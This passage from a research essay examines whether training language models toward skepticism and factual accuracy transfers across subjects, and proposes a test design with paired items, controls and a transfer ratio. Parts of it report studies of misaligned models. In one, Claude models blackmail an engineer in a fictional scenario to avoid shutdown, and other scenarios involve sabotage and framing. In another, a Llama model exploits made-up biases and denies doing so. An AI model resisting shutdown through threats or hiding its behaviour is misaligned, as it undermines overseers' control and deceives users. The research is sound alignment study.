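Another of their experiments shows how much difference the information makes. Anthropic had designed a version of Llama-3.3-70B that exploits made-up biases, such as adding country populations where they are irrelevant, and denies doing so. Dietz and colleagues gave an open copy of this model an honest persona, leaving out all training on similar tricks. The persona flagged 96.3% of the biased replies and 4.4% of the clean ones. An ordinary Llama, which had no information about the invented biases, flagged 46.1% and 1.7%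 of the same replies. The d′ was about 3.5 for the persona and 2.0 for the ordinary model. Both values are optimistic, because the researchers tried several review prompts and reported the best result.

The reviewer's prompt also named the kind of problem to look for, which is help that a model in ordinary use lacks. The village schoolteacher question is even harder because nobody tells the model to check for an invented name, and the model may fail to identify the name as invented, just as it may with the statistic.

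### Learning to write fewer false facts

If this distinction holds, a disposition should spread further than a skill. *The Curious Case of Factuality Finetuning* (2025) tests whether gains in accuracy carry over between biographies, plots of books and films, and definitions of medical terms. The researchers had each model write about these topics, split the texts into single claims, and used a probe on the model's activations to predict which claims were true. They then fine-tuned the model on only the claims predicted to be true or, if none remained, on an apology for not knowing. The table shows how many claims in Mistral-7B's new texts were supported by Wikipedia articles.

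| Tested on | Untrained | Trained on the same subject | Trained on another subject |
|---|---|---|---|
| Biographies | 30% | 77% | 69% (plots), 57% (medical terms) |
| Plots | 14% | 71% | 60% (biographies), 54% (medical terms) |
| Medical terms | 35% | 69% | 54% (biographies), 52% (plots) |

Between half and five sixths of the gain carried over. Llama-2's gains were smaller, and it became slightly less accurate about plots after training on medical terms.

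Some of the improvement came from writing less. Untrained Mistral made 63 claims in an average biography, and about 19 were right. After training on medical terms, it made nine, and about five were right. When the researchers trained Mistral on biographies with randomly chosen claims left in, its accuracy on new biographies still rose to 53%, a rise about half as large as the full gain. The tests on other subjects had no such comparison, so it isn't clear how much of the transfer came from brevity.

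Plots provide cleaner evidence. After training on biographies, Mistral still made about ten claims per plot and declined only 2.5% of requests, but correct claims per plot rose to about six, from between one and two. Its claims may have become vaguer and therefore less likely to be wrong, since the probe tended to keep less detailed ones. Choosing such claims is still a useful skill when memory is unreliable.

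Contrary to the prediction, Mistral trained on biographies declined 29% of requests for new biographies but almost none of the requests for plots or medical terms, while its accuracy improved in all three subjects. After training on plots, however, its willingness to decline did transfer to biographies, where it declined 45% of requests. Neither pattern follows from calling one ability a disposition and the other a skill.

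### Reasons, stories and cases like the test

Anthropic found another disposition that failed to spread. Earlier Claude models had sometimes blackmailed an engineer in a fictional scenario to avoid being shut down. Kutasov's group trained Claude Sonnet 4 in several ways and measured how often it misbehaved in three such scenarios, involving blackmail, sabotage and framing someone for a crime. The sizes are in tokens, which are words or parts of words.

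| Training data | Size | Misbehaviour |
|---|---|---|
| None of the below | – | 22% |
| Similar dilemmas, where the AI behaves well | 30 million | 15% |
| Similar dilemmas, where it also discusses its values | 30 million | 3% |
| More of the same | 85 million | 1% |
| Advice to users about dilemmas of their own | 3 million | 1% |

Training on dilemmas like the test did not reduce misbehaviour in an automated audit that covered other situations. Training on conversations in which the AI advises a user who faces a dilemma worked better in that audit, even though the AI has nothing to gain in those conversations. Claude Sonnet 4.5, which Anthropic trained on the test-like dilemmas, hardly ever blackmailed anyone but still misbehaved in unfamiliar situations much more often than later models.

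Kutasov and colleagues conclude that models need to learn why an action is right. The second and third rows support this, because the dilemmas were of the same kind and only the replies differed. However, the instructions for writing the better replies also asked for honesty, openness and respect for rules, so the replies differed in more than their reasoning. The quality of the advice also mattered a great deal. Misbehaviour was 19% without a final step in which Claude rewrote each reply to fit Anthropic's constitution, a document that sets out how Claude should act and why.

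In another experiment, training on documents about the constitution and stories about AIs that behave well reduced blackmail from 65% to 19%, even though the stories were not about blackmail. The stories work more like the explanation of the law of large numbers that Fong's group gave people than like the group's worked examples, though the examples alone also transferred in that study.

In the blackmail scenario, a model that went on to blackmail the engineer often noted in its written reasoning that this was ethically doubtful. It had this information but lacked the disposition to act on it. Training it to behave well in similar cases fixed the behaviour only in those cases, so a disposition, like a skill, can be limited to the situations in which it was trained.

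Nobody has tried the equivalent for source skepticism. When Kanaan's group fine-tuned models on false notices, every refusal used the same fixed sentence. Training on replies that explain what is wrong with each notice, and what would make it credible, might transfer better to legal citations. Kutasov's results make this worth trying, but they concern ethical conduct, and a good reason not to blackmail anyone applies more widely than a good reason to doubt a particular notice.

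Anthropic has since sounded less optimistic about such training. Lindsey (2026) writes in *Interpretability team priorities update* that alignment training "often generalizes poorly", and that attempts to shape Claude's character often affect its behaviour only in narrow contexts. Kutasov's group had seen a sign of this when models gave different answers about what Claude believes and what they themselves believe.

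There are exceptions. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-Characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) had AI agents design training against ten problems, including deception and sycophancy. The agents worked on several benchmarks at once for each problem. The best methods also helped on a benchmark the agents had not used and in audits with longer conversations. Using several benchmarks may have kept the training from fitting any one of them too closely, which would support the prediction that varied practice widens transfer.

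### When the easier lesson wins

The distinction between disposition and skill explains some results that otherwise look like broad transfer of judgement. For example, fine-tuning on false notices may mainly have taught models to act on signs of falsehood they already detected. Similarly, in the payphone problem, Qwen3-4B had usually detected the missing information before it learned to decline.

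It doesn't explain why training on passages failed to transfer. Luo, He and colleagues found that the model's internal activity already held useful information about whether a passage contained the answer, so fine-tuning should only have needed to teach the model to use it. Presumably, features specific to each dataset were an easier way to predict the label.

The quiz dialogues in *Spilling the Beans* made that kind of shortcut harder. Every question came with both a right and a wrong answer, so the question alone gave no clue to whether the model should admit a mistake. Li and colleagues didn't test how much this pairing contributed. The health training could do the same by pairing each dubious claim about a supplement with a well-supported claim about the same supplement.

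## How to test whether skepticism has transferred

To find out whether the health-trained model has become more careful in other domains, a small team needs test material that differs from the supplement advertisements to varying degrees. In *When and where do we apply what we learn?*, Barnett and Ceci sort studies of people along nine dimensions. Three concern what people learned: the skill itself, the change in performance it should cause, and how much they have to remember. The other six concern the circumstances: the subject, the physical setting, the time since training, the purpose, the social setting, and the modality, such as speech or writing.

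*Task, person, and experiential characteristics drive the transfer of learning* says that researchers disagree about when skills generalize partly because they still define these circumstances inconsistently. The team can avoid this problem by stating exactly what changes between training and test.

### A grid of distances

Each row of the table changes one thing and keeps the rest as it was in training.

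| What changes | Test item | Its twin |
|---|---|---|
| Only the items | An advertisement for a new supplement that cites one testimonial | The same advertisement, citing a large trial |
| Subject | A legal brief that cites an invented case | The same brief, citing a real case |
| Answer format | The testimonial advertisement, rated from 1 to 7 for credibility | The trial advertisement, rated the same way |
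| Task | Two advertisements, the first with better evidence; the model picks one | The same two, with the evidence swapped |
| Behaviour | A question about the dose used in an invented trial | The same question about a famous trial |
| Action instead of speech | An email asking the model to order an untested remedy | An equally urgent email asking it to reorder a prescribed drug |

Most of these changes correspond to Barnett and Ceci's dimensions. A new answer format is like a new modality, a new task or behaviour changes the skill, and having the model take action changes the purpose. For a model, further training takes the place of the passage of time, and memory demands depend on how many hints the prompt contains. The physical setting has no obvious equivalent.

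The rows are not ranked by difficulty. *Far transfer of retrieval-practice benefits* counts a new test format as near transfer in people. The same may be true of models, since those trained to state percentages did nearly as well when they used "high", "medium" and "low" instead. But nobody knows whether a new behaviour is further from the training than a new subject.

The team should therefore also test changes of subject and response together. Three subjects (health, a related one such as vaccine rumours, and law) and five kinds of response (the trained one, a new format, a new task, a new behaviour and an action) make 15 combinations. The village schoolteacher question is far from the training because it changes both the subject and the behaviour.

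About 200 pairs per cell would be enough to detect a large effect. Suppose training raises d′ by 0.64, from 1.28 to 1.92, as in the earlier example of training that improved judgement. With 200 pairs, the 95% margin of error on that change is about 0.4. With 50 pairs it is more than 0.8, so the team could easily miss the improvement.

### Why every item needs a twin

The test should pair each false item with a true one that matches it in everything except the evidence, including how urgent it sounds. A model that doubts everything will get every false item right and every true one wrong, so indiscriminate doubt will be easy to detect. Some of the true items should also be astonishing, like the report of Maduro's capture, or the model can pass by rejecting whatever sounds unlikely.

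Someone also has to verify that the false items are false, which can be difficult. When two annotators classified the same 60 AI-written texts for Kanaan and colleagues, their agreement was only a little better than chance (a kappa of 0.15, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect). They disagreed only about which texts were true and which were impossible to verify. Writing the items in pairs avoids much of this problem, because whoever writes them decides in advance which fact to invent.

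### Controls and repeated runs

The team needs a control model to separate the effect of the skeptical replies from that of fine-tuning in general. The control should be trained on the same advertisements, with replies that summarize each claim without judging it and have the same length and layout as the skeptical ones. A control trained only to accept or comply would make the skeptical training look better than it is, as happened in the experiment on false notices.

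A second control would show whether the health-trained model has learned anything about evidence. This control model is trained on skeptical replies to a random half of the advertisements, regardless of whether the claims are well supported. If it catches as many forged citations as the health-trained model and rejects as many real ones, only a habit of doubting has transferred.

Similarly, Kanaan's group found that prompting Llama-3.1-8B with examples of misinformation made it more doubtful but no better at telling true claims from false ones. An unrelated message had almost the same effect, so the prompt's content evidently made little difference.

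Each version of the training also needs at least three runs, because the same data can produce different models. Kanaan's group trained Llama on false notices in three runs and tested it without a credibility rating. The 95% interval for the change in harmful actions ranged from a reduction of 62 percentage points to an increase of 8. More test items would not have narrowed the interval much, because the uncertainty came from the training.

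### One subject, two or several

To test whether varied practice widens transfer, the team can train on three mixtures of the same size:

- 1,200 examples about health
- 600 about health and 600 about finance
- 300 each about health, finance, history and consumer products

None of the three includes law, so law can serve as the new subject. Earlier experiments can't settle the question, and Steyvers and colleagues never trained a model on two subjects.

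Testing three mixtures with three kinds of reply (skeptical, summarizing and random) and three runs of each combination requires 27 fine-tuned models. Giving each model 6,000 prompts would produce 162,000 responses. That is a lot for a small team, but it could be done with models of 7 or 8 billion parameters. A team without the resources for this should drop the two-subject mixture before dropping a control.

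### Doubting and checking

A skeptical reply usually expresses doubt ("I would be wary of this product") and reports the result of a check ("the advertisement doesn't cite a trial"). If training on such replies helps the model with legal citations, researchers can't tell which part was responsible.

Ahuja, Dwivedi and Kurmi (2027), in *DoubtBench*, separated the two in prompts. They gave six small models 6,400 computer-generated puzzles, such as keeping a running count, following a rule that changes halfway through, or finding an error in a log. Each model solved every puzzle with no extra instruction, with a sentence expressing doubt about itself, with an instruction to check its answer, and with both. The quantity they cared about most was

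accuracy with doubt and checking − accuracy with checking alone

Self-doubt seems to have helped Qwen 2.5 7B mostly by making it check, as a direct instruction would have. The sentence of self-doubt raised its accuracy by 12.1 percentage points over no instruction. The instruction to check raised accuracy by 15.0 points, and adding doubt to it contributed only another 0.6, which could easily be chance. Comparing self-doubt only with no instruction would therefore have made doubt itself look very effective.

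Microsoft's Phi 3.5 Mini had the opposite pattern. Self-doubt alone lowered its accuracy by 0.3 points, but adding self-doubt to an instruction to check raised it by 5.3 points. That benefit disappeared when the puzzle already included an instruction to show the steps. In the same situation, adding doubt to checking lowered Qwen's accuracy by 3.4 points.

Ahuja and colleagues tested only one wording of each instruction and didn't compare it with a neutral sentence of the same length. When they reworded 330 of the puzzles without changing the answers, the effect of adding doubt changed sign in five of 12 combinations of model and task instructions. The puzzles also contain no claims from unreliable sources, so they can't show how doubt affects belief.

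Another of their instructions told models to check the answer but not to write out any steps. When the rest of the prompt didn't ask for steps, Qwen was about 40 points less accurate with this instruction than when told only to check. Skeptical training that shortens a model's replies could therefore make it worse at tasks unrelated to skepticism, which is another reason to match the length of the control's replies.

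The team can use the same four prompts on the legal items. If the untrained model, when told to check, does as well as the health-trained model does without instruction, the training may have taught the model little more than to check without being told. That would still be valuable, since most users won't tell the model to check. With a larger budget, the team could train one copy of the model on replies that only express doubt and another on replies that only check.

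The main result should come from testing the model without any added prompt, because models were more careful with false notices when they had to rate them first. If the model fails this test, the team can add a reminder and then a list of checks, as van Peppen's group did with students, to find the step at which it fails.

### Overlap and later training

When Kanaan and colleagues deliberately used prompt examples that shared wording with the test items, two of three models appeared better at telling genuine texts from generated ones. Software can find shared phrases and near-duplicates, but it won't find every kind of overlap. *DoubtBench* generated four separate sets of puzzles from the same 33 templates, so consistent results across the sets don't show that a model would do as well on another type of puzzle.

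Training and test subjects can overlap too. Steyvers and colleagues trained their models on academic questions that included some on law as well as health, so their legal test wasn't entirely new to the models either. Similarly, the advertisements used to train the health model might mention lawsuits over supplements. The team should find and remove such material before training.

The last part of the test is to see whether the skepticism survives further training. A company might fine-tune the health-trained model to answer customers' emails, and fine-tuning on ordinary questions has made other models more likely to invent answers. The team should fine-tune the model on about a thousand such emails, then repeat the whole grid.

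Even a little training can affect how a model performs in other subjects. Damani and colleagues fine-tuned one version of a model on 500 worked examples of how to analyse its uncertainty before training it on mathematics with RLCR. In other subjects, this version was better at telling its right answers from its wrong ones, but it answered only 44% of questions correctly, compared with 51% for the version trained without the examples.

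### A transfer ratio

The team could summarize how much of an improvement carried over with a simple ratio:

transfer ratio = gain on untrained subjects / gain on the trained subject

A ratio of 1 means the whole gain carried over, and 0 means none did. If the trained subject improved, a negative ratio means the training made the model worse elsewhere. Neither Damani's group nor Steyvers's reports this ratio, but readers can calculate it from the average gains in their published results.

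| Training | Compared with | Ratio for ECE | Ratio for AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| RLCR on HotpotQA | Untrained model | 0.38 | 0.93 |
| RLCR on HotpotQA | Ordinary reinforcement learning | 0.74 | 0.95 |
| RLCR on mathematics | Untrained model | 0.69 | 0.64 |
| RLCR on mathematics | Ordinary reinforcement learning | 1.50 | 0.40 |
| GPT-4.1-mini on three subjects, tested on new benchmarks | Untrained model | 0.06 | 0.30 |
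| GPT-4.1-mini on one subject, tested on the other two | Untrained model | 0.81 | 0.31 |
| Llama-3.1-70B on three subjects, tested on new benchmarks | Untrained model | 0.27 | 0.49 |

For example, RLCR training on HotpotQA reduced ECE by 0.50 on that dataset and by 0.19 on others, a ratio of 0.38. It raised AUROC by 0.15 on HotpotQA and by 0.14 on others, a ratio of 0.93. Because the published scores have only two decimal places, the second ratio could be anywhere between about 0.8 and 1.1.

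The experiments behind the 0.93 and 0.30 figures differ in too many ways to conclude that RLCR transfers discrimination three times as well as supervised training on consistency targets. Damani's group started with a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model that had no instruction training, while the other group started with GPT-4.1-mini, which had already been trained to follow instructions. The two groups also used different questions for both training and testing.

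They also left different amounts of room for improvement. GPT-4.1-mini's average ECE on the new benchmarks was only 0.22 before training, while its ECE in the trained subjects fell by 0.53. Even perfect calibration on the new benchmarks would therefore have given a ratio of 0.41. For RLCR, the highest possible ratio was 0.80.

The choice of test can matter more than the training. When Steyvers and colleagues trained GPT-4.1-mini on one subject and tested it on the other two, the ECE ratio was 0.81 instead of 0.06. The model had been very overconfident in all three subjects, so learning to state lower confidence in one improved its calibration in the others. The AUROC ratio was almost the same in both tests, which is a good reason to trust it more than the ECE ratio.

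A gain in calibration can look like excellent transfer even when the model has become less accurate. In one of those single-subject results, the model's ECE on school mathematics fell from 0.75 to 0.38 after training on trivia, but its accuracy also fell, from 21% to 6%. The team should always report accuracy next to the ratio.

The ratios also depend on the comparison model. For RLCR on mathematics, the ECE ratio is 0.69 when the comparison is with the untrained model and 1.50 when it is with a model that had ordinary reinforcement learning. The AUROC ratio falls from 0.64 to 0.40 with the same change. Ordinary training had already improved calibration in mathematics and worsened it elsewhere, so RLCR had less room to improve it in mathematics than in other subjects. The comparison with ordinary training is better for judging what the calibration reward contributed.

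### When the ratio breaks down

The ratio is a poor measure of transfer when the gain on the trained subject is small. Training Llama-3.1-70B on trivia raised its AUROC on new trivia questions by just 0.01. Its AUROC rose by 0.05 on academic questions and fell by 0.02 on mathematics, so the ratios are 5 and −2.

Different measures of the same training can also disagree. In *Retrieval-Augmented Linguistic Calibration*, Yeh, Dong and colleagues (2026) fitted a simple correction to models' confidence on each of three datasets in turn, then had a model rewrite the answers with hedges such as "probably" to match the corrected confidence. They tested each correction on all three datasets, and more researchers should publish this kind of grid.

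One of Yeh and colleagues' measures is how surprising the truth is to a reader who believes the models' hedges. The correction fitted on academic questions reduced this surprise by 11% on new academic questions and by 35% on reading comprehension, a ratio of about 3. But there was little to correct on academic questions, where the models' wording was only 5 points too confident, compared with 29 on reading comprehension. The surprise even increased in two of the five models. On a version of expected calibration error, the reductions were 38% on academic questions and 21% on reading comprehension, a ratio of 0.54.

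This correction only rescales confidence, so it gives the model no new information about which answers are right. On the academic questions, AUROC rose only from 0.51 to 0.53. The transfer ratio for calibration can therefore be large even when the model barely improves at telling right answers from wrong ones.

The team should calculate a ratio only when the gain on the trained subject is well outside its margin of error, and should always publish both gains. They should compare the three training mixtures by the gain in law, not by the ratio. The four-subject mixture has only 300 examples about health, so its gain in health may be smaller, which would raise the ratio even if the model is no better at law.

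### Reading the results

For each cell of the grid, the team can compare the skeptical model's d′ and threshold c with those of the summarizing control. A change in d′ counts only if it exceeds its margin of error, and "flat" means that the test detected no change, though there may have been one.

When d′ rises, the threshold c can move towards doubt even though the model accepts just as many true claims as before, as happened in the earlier example of training that improved judgement. A shift towards doubt is harmful only if the model also rejects more of the true twins, so the team should check directly how often it rejects them.

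Here is what the four possible outcomes would mean for the legal citations.

| Discrimination (d′) | Threshold (c) | What transferred | What the health-trained model does with legal citations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Up | Not moved | Better judgement | It rejects more invented cases and accepts more real ones |
| Up | Moved towards doubt | Better judgement, possibly with unwanted doubt | It rejects more invented cases, but may also reject more real ones |
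| Flat | Moved towards doubt | Only doubt | It rejects more invented cases and more real ones, which helps only if it was too trusting before |
| Flat | Not moved | Nothing that the test could detect | It accepts about as many invented and real cases as before, so it probably needs training on legal material |
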